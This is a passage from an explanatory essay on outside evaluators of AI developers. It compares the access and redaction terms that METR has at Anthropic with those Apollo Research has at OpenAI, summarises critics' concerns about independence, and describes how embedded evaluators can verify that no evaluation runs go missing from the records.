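AI developers have rarely given outsiders a complete set of records. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observed in January that external evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. Developers could also restrict publication. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post about it.

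In September, Anthropic and OpenAI said outside evaluators should control their own findings. However, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports.

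Later agreements were more open. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR on October 15, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and thezvi quotes more of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

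| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI approves in advance which employees the team can talk to |
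| Company's control over reports | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's right to object | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

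SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Among OpenAI's assessors, Transluce has the task closest to auditing evaluation records. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training.

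Critics found OpenAI's terms too narrow. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and chooses which employees they meet. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that such assessments have no standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

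Those limits matter in an audit of evaluation records because a discarded run may leave no trace in the official log. An employee might remember the run or mention it in a message to a colleague, but an assessor who can speak only to approved employees is less likely to hear about it.

Money can also affect independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. For the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free credits for its models. They disclosed this, along with OpenAI's right to redact non-public information. They also admitted that trying not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of their decisions about the text. An auditor of grant records should make similar disclosures, including who chose the auditor and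 which records the agency withheld.

Unlike an auditor who arrives a year later, embedded evaluators are present while the tests run. They can issue the nonces themselves, save the log's root every evening, and compare the number of runs they saw start with the number of records the developer later presents.
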